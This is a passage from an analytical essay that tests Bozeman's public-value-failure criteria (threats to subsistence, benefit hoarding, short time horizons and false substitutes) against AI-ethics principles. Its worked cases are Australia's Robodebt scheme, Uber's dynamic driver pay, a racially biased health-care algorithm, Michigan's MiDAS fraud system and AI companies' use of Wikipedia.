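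The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, hosts several of these schemes because its founders assumed that reasonable people might classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so it cannot provide a reliable count of incidents by the principle they violated. If somebody added a scheme for that purpose, getting coders to agree would be a problem there too.

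### Objections and replies

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, whose ethical principles many of the lists resemble. Doctors broadly share the aim of protecting their patients' health, but AI developers have no equivalent shared aim and often work for companies whose interests differ from those of the people their systems affect. John P. Nelson adds, in an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that what benefits one group, such as managers, often harms another, such as workers.

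A defender of the lists can reply that this objection mainly applies to using them as guidance. A food inspector can establish that a kitchen is dirty whether or not the cook cares about hygiene. In a public office, the law also usually sets the aim that the profession lacks. The rent-support scheme, for example, exists to help eligible tenants. The objection is harder to answer for a private company's hiring software, because the assessor would have to decide how to weigh the applicants' interests against the employer's before calling the result unfair.

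Principles also conflict, and the lists seldom rank them. Suppose the office stopped a payment because a neighbour reported a second adult in the flat. A full explanation to the tenant might expose the neighbour. Yurrita and colleagues arrange values in a circle, with privacy and explainability on opposite sides, so that people with different stakes in the system can see such tensions and negotiate. This provides a procedure but does not guarantee an answer. Many failures, however, involve no such conflict. For example, the office does not need to stop paying eligible households to protect anyone's privacy. Bozeman's criteria are also unweighted, so the lack of a ranking is a poor reason to prefer them to the lists.

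Nelson's more damaging point is that people who disagree about AI ethics can agree only on "the tamest of terms". His example is a sentence, signed by a hundred prominent figures, that calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He thinks hardly anyone could disagree with it, and doubts that it helps to reduce the risk. But he accepts that principles can acquire content if communities, governments and businesses debate them, put them into practice and revise them. On that view, a list's vagueness may be temporary.

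Whether the lists get that far depends partly on enforcement. Luke Munn, in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), called the principles toothless. Thilo Hagendorff, quoted in *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, similarly complained that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims". The figures from Corrêa and colleagues support them. Of the 200 documents, 98 per cent offer guidelines without legal force, 4.5 per cent propose binding rules (a document can do both), and only 2 per cent include practical tools. Even among government documents, fewer than one in five propose binding rules.

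Most of those documents date from before 2020, and legislators have since passed laws on AI. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) credits early lists of principles with informing the European Union's AI Act. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the Act counts a malfunction as a "serious incident" if it leads to a breach of legal duties protecting fundamental rights, and that such incidents must be reported within fifteen days. There are also technical standards for managing AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001, and researchers have devised an audit procedure for a New York City law on hiring software.

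These laws and standards answer the criticism that breaching a principle has no consequences. They do less to clarify what the principles mean, because an assessor who applies the Act compares the office's conduct with specific legal duties and relies little on the principle behind them. Where the law does not apply, the principles remain vague. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* still finds that the lists rarely give operational detail on matters such as monitoring a system after launch.

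A list can also lead people to improve a system that nobody should have built. The rent-support office could add clear letters, bias tests and an appeals desk to software whose purpose is to cut spending by a tenth regardless of need. Defenders of the lists can point to proportionality, at the top of UNESCO's principles, which ordinarily means that a measure should go no further than a legitimate aim requires. This gives an assessor grounds to question whether the office needs the software at all. Kim and colleagues also assess the initial case for a system, a stage that many other tools neglect.

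In 2024 the OECD added a clause under which people should be able to safely override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing "undue harm" or exhibits "undesired behaviour". The finance ministry might see neither, because it wanted lower spending and got it.

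## Threats to subsistence: automated debts and algorithmic pay

Bozeman's *Public-Value Failure*, the 2002 article that introduced the criteria, limits this failure to cases where "market transactions threaten fundamental human subsistence". The rent-support office seems an obvious case because it stops money that its tenants live on, but the criterion may be too narrow to include it.

### The wording and an amendment

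On a strict reading, the criterion applies only if somebody buys or sells something. The harm does not have to have happened yet, but it must be more than a loss of comfort.

Pay on a platform such as Uber can meet this test, because drivers sell their work at a price that the company's software sets. Australia's Robodebt scheme falls outside the 2002 wording, however poor its victims were, because a government that wrongly demands money takes it by legal authority and trades nothing for it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's automated accusations of unemployment fraud fall outside it for the same reason. The Australian government's use of private debt collectors is a weak reason to include Robodebt, even though their contracts are market transactions, because the debts would have been just as false if officials had collected them.

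The simplest amendment is to add the state, so that the criterion reads "market transactions or the decisions of public bodies threaten fundamental human subsistence." This fits the rest of the theory better than the original wording, because Bozeman and Sarewitz define public values failure as a failure of both the market and the public sector. It would also be strange if only merchants could violate a right to subsistence. Bozeman's later slides drop the reference to markets, but they add human dignity, which an insulting letter can offend without endangering someone's food or rent.

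The amendment has two drawbacks. It extends the criterion from cases that an economist would miss, such as the grain shipped out of a starving district, to plain official wrongdoing, which courts and auditors can already recognise. The added cases also do not fit Bozeman's grid, because a debt demand involves no market that could fail or succeed.

The amended criterion could also become too broad. Taxes, fines and benefit cuts all take money from poor people, and a government's opponents could call any of them a threat to subsistence. The amended criterion therefore needs a threshold more urgently than the original did.

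### Robodebt

Australia's income support depends on what a claimant earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the recovery scheme, describes the method. An automated process took a person's annual earnings from tax records, averaged them over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they could not.

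In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefits only when she is out of work, and truthfully reports no earnings. To keep the sums simple, the example assumes that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
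|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged earnings | Not relevant | A$150 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt is A$5,850. The average is A$1,000 too low while she works and A$1,000 too high while she does not, but the errors don't cancel out because the department looked only for under-reporting. Someone who earned a steady A$1,000 a fortnight and hid it in the same 13 fortnights would have an identical tax record and would really owe A$5,850. Averaged income was a poor proxy for the fortnightly income of anyone with irregular work. The scheme began in 2015 and went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so the woman might have had to find payslips about five years old to clear herself.

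The government was warned before the scheme started. According to LSJ, an Australian legal journal, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that the proposal put to cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Cabinet's spending committee approved the proposal as a budget measure.

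By the end of 2016 critics were complaining publicly that the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 while it made improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed. Meanwhile, tribunals were rejecting averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but these rulings did not stop the scheme. It ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law.

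The scale became clear when the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021. Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and had recovered about A$751 million. The government had agreed to the settlement in 2020. That year it also reduced to zero all debts based on averaging, according to Australia's financial regulator (APRA, 2024). Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in June 2020. As social services minister in 2015, he had authorised the department to develop the proposal.

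The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the department's averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. The anti-corruption commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the cabinet submission was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings.

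In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. The settlement won approval in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that financed the lawsuit has since gone to an appeals court over its own payout. In September 2026 parliament passed a bill to protect the victims' payments. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the plan was to exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and income tests. Without an exemption, compensation for debts based on imaginary income might have counted as income and reduced the victims' benefits.

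Under the amended criterion, Robodebt threatened the subsistence of some of its victims but probably not all. The woman's false debt equals almost ten fortnights of full benefit, and she could not pay that if she were still out of work. But the scheme also pursued people over benefits they had received years before, and some of them must have had good jobs by then. A false debt of A$300 would have wronged them without endangering their food or housing. The total of A$1.76 billion does not show how many people were in each position.

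The failure also meets the wider definition, under which no other institution provides what the public value requires. A tribunal could protect claimants who appealed, but not those who did not understand the letter or assumed that the government was right. The Ombudsman made matters worse in 2017 by giving the scheme an independent endorsement.

### Uber's dynamic pay

Uber's British drivers once knew how the company calculated their pay. The fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed 20 per cent of it, later 25. Uber announced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023, and the system seems to have covered the whole country by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

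In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) investigated what happened to Uber drivers' pay. The researchers, all at the University of Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Data protection law entitles people to a copy of the information a company holds about them, and 258 drivers volunteered the data they had obtained from Uber, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The records came from Uber's own systems, but the files had no common trip number, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by timestamp.

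Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. An employment tribunal counted all the time a driver is logged in and available, a view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. The pay figures below compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation, but the costs of fuel, insurance and maintenance are not deducted.

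| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | Down 14% |
| Hourly pay, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | Down 3% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% | None |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% | Up 4 points |

Longer waits between jobs appear to account for most of the fall in pay. Dividing £22.20 by £37.01 suggests that drivers spent about 60 per cent of their available time on work that Uber pays for before the change. The same calculation gives 53 per cent afterwards. These estimates are rough, because averages do not divide exactly. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many people. If they were right, a return to the old pay formula would not by itself restore their earnings.

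Uber's share of the fare could stay the same on average while most drivers did worse, because the share now varies so much. Uber takes more than half of some fares, while others do not cover the driver's pay. It tends to take a larger share of higher fares. The amount Uber keeps after paying the driver, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour on a trip, although the earlier figure comes from a period that included the pandemic.

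The researchers also followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout the two years. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 were worse off while 21 were better off. By the paper's own figures, this drop is smaller than the full sample's, although the paper calls it larger.

Pay also became harder to predict, which matters to drivers who have rent to pay. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay for the next year's. A model trained on 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but one trained on 2022 did worse for 2023 than guessing the average. By 2024, the previous year's trips predicted pay well again, so experienced drivers may have only temporarily lost their sense of what a job should pay.

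The 258 drivers are a small part of a British workforce of about 100,000, and people who ask a campaigning organisation for help may have had more trouble than most. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), a spokesperson said Uber did not recognise the figures and that British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. That does not contradict the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more drivers work or they work longer. Uber also cited the weekly summaries that show drivers how it divided their fares. It introduced a weekly average of the split after most of the trips in the study, and it still does not give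 the split for each trip.

In September 2026 an affiliate of Worker Info Exchange began a collective court action against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) explains that the action accuses Uber of breaking European data protection law by letting software make decisions that significantly affect drivers. The consultancy Oxera estimated for the claimants that two-thirds of British drivers had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year (Noovo Info, *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne*, 2026). In the Netherlands, Oxera put the share at 48 per cent and the average loss at €7,508. Uber categorically denies the allegations.

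### When low pay threatens subsistence

A fall in pay does not necessarily threaten subsistence, and Bozeman's wording gives no figure for when it does. The minimum wage is a convenient threshold. TaxiPoint reported that many drivers earn less than that after costs, but the Oxford study did not measure costs, so it can't confirm this. The adult minimum was £11.44 an hour from April 2024, so a driver earning the average of £19.06 would fall below it only if costs exceeded about £7.60 an hour, which is possible for someone who rents a car.

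The minimum wage is also the wrong threshold because it ignores a worker's household. A student who lives with her parents can eat well on less than the minimum, while a parent of four can earn more and still run out of money. Under a better, household-based threshold, a transaction or decision would threaten subsistence if it left a household unable to pay for a month's food, housing, heating and necessary medicine. The analyst would first deduct the costs of working, then count savings, other income and any benefits the household can actually get. A month is a reasonable period because rent is often due monthly and one bad week should not determine the result.

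Suppose two drivers each work 45 hours a week at the study's average rates and spend £300 a week on their cars. Each has £699 a week left before dynamic pricing and about £558 after it. One needs £500 a week for essentials and can still manage. The other supports a larger family, needs £600 and is now £42 short. Both earn about £12.40 an hour after costs, which is above the minimum wage, but only the second driver's household is under threat. If state benefits cover the £42, there is no public values failure, although taxpayers then make up for Uber's low pay.

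Even the second driver may be better off with Uber than with no work, since otherwise he would quit. But his subsistence can still be threatened, just as people in the hungry district went hungry although its grain merchants made only voluntary sales. Uber may not be to blame for all of a driver's poverty, however. To attribute the threat to dynamic pricing, an analyst has to show that the household could have managed under the old system, as this one could.

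By this standard, the published evidence shows that dynamic pay may endanger some households, but not that it has done so. Hourly averages are not enough to establish that, and Uber does not know what its drivers' families need. A survey of drivers' rent, debts and other income would be more useful than data on another million trips.

Automatic deactivation is a clearer danger because it cuts off all of a driver's income from the platform. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating accounts without properly informing the drivers, according to Noovo Info. Uber said it would appeal. A driver with no savings or other work could cross the subsistence threshold within a month of losing an account.

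### Non-maleficence and the right to social security

Non-maleficence, the principle of avoiding harm, is much broader than the subsistence criterion because it covers injury, distress and financial loss at any income. The right to social security is narrower in that it covers entitlements against the state but not what a company pays its drivers. It protects those entitlements whether or not people would go hungry without them. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises the right, but in practice claimants rely on national legislation that sets who is eligible and for how much.

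An analyst with access to the documents of the time could have raised the alarm at these points:

| Test | Robodebt | Uber's dynamic pay |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to social security | November 2014, on the legal advice | Never |
| Non-maleficence | Before launch, if someone tried irregular earnings; by late 2016 from complaints | As a risk in 2023; with evidence of harm in June 2025 |
| Subsistence, 2002 wording | Never | As a risk in 2023; still unproven |
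| Subsistence, amended | As a risk before launch; as a failure by April 2017 | As a risk in 2023; still unproven |

Legal objections were the earliest and clearest warning about Robodebt, and they required no theory of public values. But the legal test depends on what the law says. The Department of Social Services had originally thought that averaging would require new legislation. If parliament had passed it in 2015, the same woman would have received the same demand for A$5,850, and it would have been lawful. An analyst using the amended criterion could still have raised the same objection as before, though a lawyer relying on the statute could not.

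Non-maleficence would also still have applied if the law had changed, although an official in 2015 would have had few lists of AI principles to consult, since most came out later. It covers distress better than the subsistence criterion does. Community Legal Centres Australia records that the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A false accusation of debt can cause terrible distress to someone who still has enough money for food and rent, and an analyst who looked only for threats to subsistence could overlook that person.

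Non-maleficence is quicker to apply to Uber than subsistence because it is broader. The OECD's *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classified the pricing system as an incident in June 2025 because of economic harm and violations of labour rights. It treated the harm as a direct result of the algorithm, a stronger conclusion than Binns and colleagues felt able to draw about hourly pay. Applying the subsistence criterion would have taken longer because it required evidence about households that nobody had collected, but a regulator could have used it to identify which drivers needed help first.

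## Benefit hoarding: who captures the gains

Benefit hoarding requires someone to gain by capturing something public and leaving less of it for everyone else, whereas a household can fall below the subsistence threshold without anyone else gaining. Bozeman and Sarewitz also describe benefit hoarding more loosely, as a small group capturing most of the benefits of a policy meant for a large group.

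### Three tests

The criterion contains three tests, and a case has to meet all of them:

- **Public benefit:** Did public money pay for the thing, or does society agree that everyone in some group should have it?
- **Capture:** Did an identifiable group gain control of it, or get more of it than the policy intended?
- **Distribution:** Do other people who should have it now get less?

Suppose a city has free tennis courts, which residents book through an app. A few resellers write bots that take every evening slot as soon as it opens, then sell the slots for $30 each. The courts are a public service, the resellers have captured the bookings, and residents who can't spare $30 no longer play in the evening. Similar situations fail at least one test:

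| Situation | Public benefit? | Capture? | Distribution narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers' bots take the free slots (benefit hoarding) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rich family builds its own court (inequality) | No | No | No |
| The only maker of rackets overcharges (monopoly profit) | No | Yes | Yes |
| The app's face scan rejects darker-skinned residents, and their slots stay empty (algorithmic bias) | Yes | No | Yes |

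Uber's large share of some fares is closest to the racket maker's profit, because a private car journey is not a public service.

Inequality is harder to separate from hoarding when public money is involved. Bozeman's 2020 essay in Issues in Science and Technology cites a study which found that, between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by more than two years for the richest 5 per cent of Americans and barely changed for the poorest 5 per cent. Taxpayers of all incomes fund medical research, and Bozeman considers this gap a failure of public values. He may well be right, but he also mentions smoking and poor nutrition as causes, and no group has taken control of the research. Without the capture test, benefit hoarding would cover almost every unequal outcome in a country that funds science.

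### A health programme that used cost to measure need

The word "capture" suggests that somebody grabbed something. In the best-known study of bias in health software, nobody did.

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could also enrol them.

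The score predicted what the patient's care would cost the following year, which served as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. Cost usually rises with need, because sicker people use more care. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination.

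Suppose two patients are equally ill with diabetes and kidney disease. One sees every specialist, and their care costs $30,000 a year. The other can't get time off work and misses appointments, so their care costs $28,199. If the software assigns nurses only to patients whose predicted costs are above $29,000, only the first patient gets one, although the second may need the help more. Predicting costs more accurately would not help, because the software has already predicted both correctly.

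At the real cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers estimated the effect of correcting this in two ways:

| Measure | Original software | After correction | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of patients chosen automatically | 17.7% | 46.5% | A simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black patients |
| Extra chronic illnesses among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores | 48,772 | 7,758 | A new target that combined health with cost, applied to the developer's national data |

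The often-remembered figure of 46.5 per cent came from a simulation rather than working software. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent if it predicted chronic illness. Changing the target nearly doubled their share but left it far below the simulated figure.

The developer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients and began working with the researchers on a better version. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal funding to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such software. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence of how a proxy can fail, but not of how any current product performs.

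Whether this was benefit hoarding depends partly on who paid. About 29 per cent of the patients had Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and the rest had commercial insurance. The public-benefit test is easy to meet for Medicare patients. For the others, an analyst would have to show that society had agreed to distribute this kind of care by need. Such an agreement is less obvious in the United States than in a country with a national health service.

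The capture test is also debatable. In the simulation, about 29 of every 100 automatic places passed from healthier white patients to sicker Black patients. The white patients who held those places had done nothing to get them and probably did not know how the software had chosen them. But Bozeman and Sarewitz's wording does not mention intent, and a patient who goes without a nurse is no better off because the capture was unintended. It seems reasonable to count unintended capture, provided somebody else received the benefit. The distribution test is straightforward, because fewer places went to the people the programme was for.

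An assessor who started from fairness would first have to choose a definition of it. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes several, including the first two below. The other two are versions of calibration, which requires that a given score mean the same thing for each group.

| Definition of fairness | Result for the health software |
|---|---|
| Unawareness: the software does not use race | Pass |
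| Demographic parity: it selects each group at a similar rate | Fail, but in Black patients' favour: they were 12% of the sample and 18% of those chosen |
| Calibration on cost: patients with the same score cost about the same | Pass |
| Calibration on health: patients with the same score are about equally ill | Fail, to Black patients' disadvantage |

Fairness alone does not determine which row matters. The researchers chose health because the programme's stated purpose was to manage complex health needs, and an analyst of benefit hoarding must also establish that purpose before applying any test. Still, fairness is the more useful criterion in this case. Checking calibration on health revealed the problem, measured its size and showed how to fix it, and the check works the same way whether Medicare or a private insurer pays.

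### Michigan's fraud penalties

In the hospital, some patients gained at the expense of others. In Michigan, the main winner was the agency that ran the software.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, records that it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that state auditors found it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. In October 2013 it started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. Until August 2015, the agency in many cases demanded money without any staff member checking the result.

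A later review found that 93 per cent of the computer's decisions were wrong. This rate is easy to misuse because it applies only to cases that the computer decided (Associated Press, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Welcomes Opportunity to Work with Legislature* (2017) counts about 22,000 such cases among roughly 50,000 fraud findings. That implies about 20,500 false findings, which fits the more than 20,000 that the state had confirmed by early 2017 (InsuranceNewsNet, *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*). Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the same rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would nearly triple the number of errors.

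The number of victims is also uncertain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Reaches Agreement in Suit Over Computer Determined Fraud Cases* (2017) reports that about 40,000 residents' cases were under review. Later accounts, including *Governing with AI*, a 2026 policy brief by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, often treat all of these residents as falsely accused. That may be close to the truth, since a lawyer in the 2017 case expected more than 35,000 people to be entitled to have their findings reversed.

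Falsely accused workers faced large penalties. Federal law requires a penalty of 15 per cent of the overpayment, but Michigan charged 400 per cent. The Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group, gives the example of a worker who would owe $5,000 after being accused of wrongly receiving $1,000. Bridge Michigan reported on Jason Doss, a Ford worker who disputed the accusation. The agency took a quarter of his pay, more than $14,000 in all, and said he still owed nearly $70,000, including more than $62,000 in penalties.

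Of the bill, the $1,000 returned to the trust fund that pays unemployment benefits, and the $4,000 penalty went into a separate account. Under Justia's *2022 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2022), that account pays for the agency's administration and for job training, among other things. It grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $154.7 million in 2016, largely because of false fraud findings, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy. However, the account also receives penalties from employers, according to Gielczyk's *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (2019), so the increase does not measure what the state wrongly took. In one year's budget, the state spent $25.6 million from the account on a training programme. In January 2017 the governor signed a law that moved another $10 million into the state's general budget, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawyer to judge*.

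The state settled a federal lawsuit in 2017 and a larger class action in 2022. A court approved the second settlement, for $20 million, in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, an average of about $6,700 each before any legal fees. The class was small because the state's Supreme Court had restricted it to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). The state had also refunded money to people separately. But Kohl, who represented some of the victims, writes that the agency was still collecting from people who had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal, even if it had sent the notice to an old address.

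On a strict reading, neither sum in the MiDAS case meets both the public-benefit test and the capture test, though the case looks like obvious hoarding. The $1,000 was a public benefit, but it went back into the fund for other claimants, so it fails the capture test. The agency's account captured the $4,000, but that money came from workers' own wages and tax refunds, so it fails the public-benefit test.

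On a broader reading, the public benefit is the protection that unemployment insurance offers everyone who qualifies. The agency turned part of that scheme into a source of revenue, while eligible people lost their protection. This is close enough to Bozeman and Sarewitz's looser wording to count as hoarding, even though the agency was a public body and spent some of the money on training for workers. A more familiar case would be a contractor paid from the savings. Seizing wages is a separate wrong, which may belong under the amended subsistence criterion.

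Even an awkward diagnosis of hoarding would be useful because it requires an analyst to find out who gained. Here the analyst would find the penalty account, a failure driver that gave the agency a financial reason to tolerate false findings, though this does not prove that anyone wanted them. The reforms that Kohl describes leave the incentive in place. Michigan has cut the penalty to 100 per cent, and the US Department of Labor has told states not to let software make such decisions without human review, but under the 2022 text of the law, penalties still went to the account that funds the agency.

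A fairness audit could miss all this. If MiDAS had wrongly accused 93 per cent of the people it flagged in every racial group, an auditor who compared error rates between groups would have found no disparity. Procedural fairness, an older standard, is a much better test because it entitles people to know the accusation and answer it before the state takes their money, whether wages or benefits. MiDAS plainly failed that test, and an assessor could establish this on the first day without tracing where the money went.

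### Wikipedia and the AI companies

AI companies use Wikipedia to train their models and to answer users' questions. Volunteers write the encyclopedia, and its licence lets anyone copy the text, even for profit, if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Critics accuse the companies of taking a shared resource and leaving a charity to pay for it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has published figures on those bills. In April 2025 it reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs (bots) collecting material for AI. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, because they also read obscure pages in bulk. Wikimedia has to supply those pages from its central data centres, whereas it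 keeps copies of popular pages close to readers, which makes them cheap to deliver.

In October 2025 the foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent compared with the same months of 2024. It thought generative AI and social media were changing how people look for information, partly because search engines now often answer questions directly. Fewer visits could mean fewer new volunteers and donors.

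Some companies do pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which provides fast and reliable access to the content in a convenient format. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners. They are paying for delivery, since the articles remain free to copy.

Wikipedia meets the public-benefit test, although no government provides it. Bozeman and Sarewitz treat the world's stock of crop varieties as a public good that farmers built up over millennia, and an encyclopedia that volunteers built up over 25 years is similar. It is less clear that AI companies have captured this good. They earn money from the articles and have shifted some costs onto the charity that runs Wikipedia, but they don't control the encyclopedia. The unpaid server costs are closer to an externality,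 like smoke at a bus stop, and a fee for heavy users is a standard remedy.

The case does not meet the distribution test for benefit hoarding, because a company that copies an article leaves the original in place, whereas sterile seeds could have left a farmer with nothing to sow. The companies' defenders can also argue that chatbots spread the knowledge more widely. A student whose language has only a small Wikipedia can ask a chatbot to explain an English article in her own language, at her own level, and then ask about the part she did not understand. The chatbot may make mistakes or omit the source, which matters, but she still has access to more knowledge than before.

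The benefit at stake could also be the AI model itself, since companies built it partly from common resources. Bozeman and Sarewitz reason this way about medical technologies that grew out of public research. The foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It distinguishes an open licence from a public good, because people may lack the data, computing power and expertise to use a system that is free to copy. According to the foreword, no AI system has yet been formally recognised as a digital public good. This is a good argument that the companies hold most of the power over AI, but a weaker one that they are hoarding Wikipedia's knowledge, which people can still read for free and can often get from a free chatbot.

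In December 2024, after former president Jimmy Carter died, many people streamed a long video of one of his debates from Wikimedia's servers. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour. The foundation said bots had already used up much of the spare capacity. An hour of slow pages is not a public values failure, but the case would meet the distribution test if falling traffic left Wikipedia with too few editors to keep its articles accurate and the companies charged for the better information.

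A principle of fairness again covers a complaint that the benefit hoarding criterion does not. A volunteer who spent fifty evenings writing about the rivers of Malawi may resent a company that sells answers based on her work without naming her. This isn't benefit hoarding, because nobody has lost access to the articles. Her fairness complaint is strongest about the company's failure to give the credit that the licence requires, and weaker about the profit, because she agreed to commercial use when she published.

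## Short time horizons and false substitutes

A society can lose something it values without anyone capturing the benefit, because officials or managers accept a gain they can measure in exchange for something the measure leaves out. Two of Bozeman's criteria cover such exchanges: short time horizons, where the measure leaves out later consequences, and false substitutes, where it leaves out whatever the replacement cannot do.

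### Discounting, compensation and bad proxies

A short time horizon is a failure only if it works against a public value, so ordinary impatience does not count. Most people would rather have £100 today than next year, and economists account for this by discounting, which gives a cost less weight the later it falls. At a yearly rate r, a cost C due in t years has a present value of C ÷ (1 + r)^t.

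Suppose a town can repaint its steel bridge now for £1 million or replace it in twenty years for £3 million. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the later bill is worth about £1.66 million today, so repainting is cheaper. At 7 per cent it is worth about £775,000, so waiting is cheaper. Councillors can argue about the rate, but both calculations include the later bill. If their time horizon is so short that they count only costs before the next election, they leave that bill out whatever the rate. This becomes a public values failure if, say, the bridge closes and ambulances can't reach half the town.

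The distinction weakens over long periods. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, £1 million of flood damage a hundred years from now is valued at about £1,150 today, so an official who discounts this heavily will largely ignore harm that far off. Bozeman and Sarewitz think people care about unborn generations for reasons other than economic rationality, so they make government responsible for taking the longer view.

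The substitutability criterion depends on what counts as a satisfactory substitute. Compensation is satisfactory if it restores roughly what the person lost, as when an insurer pays for a stolen bicycle and the owner buys another. Bozeman and Sarewitz give the Ford Pinto as an example of unsatisfactory compensation. The car's petrol tank could explode, and by their account Ford did not fix the fault because the repair would have cost more than the expected lawsuits. A dead driver's family should get the money, but it does not replace the driver. Bozeman and Sarewitz accept that carmakers cannot avoid such trade-offs, since a totally safe car would be either unaffordable or unable to move. A decision therefore doesn't fail the criterion merely because it puts a price on risk. The criterion fits best when somebody knows of a particular danger and treats later payment as a good enough reason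 not to fix it.

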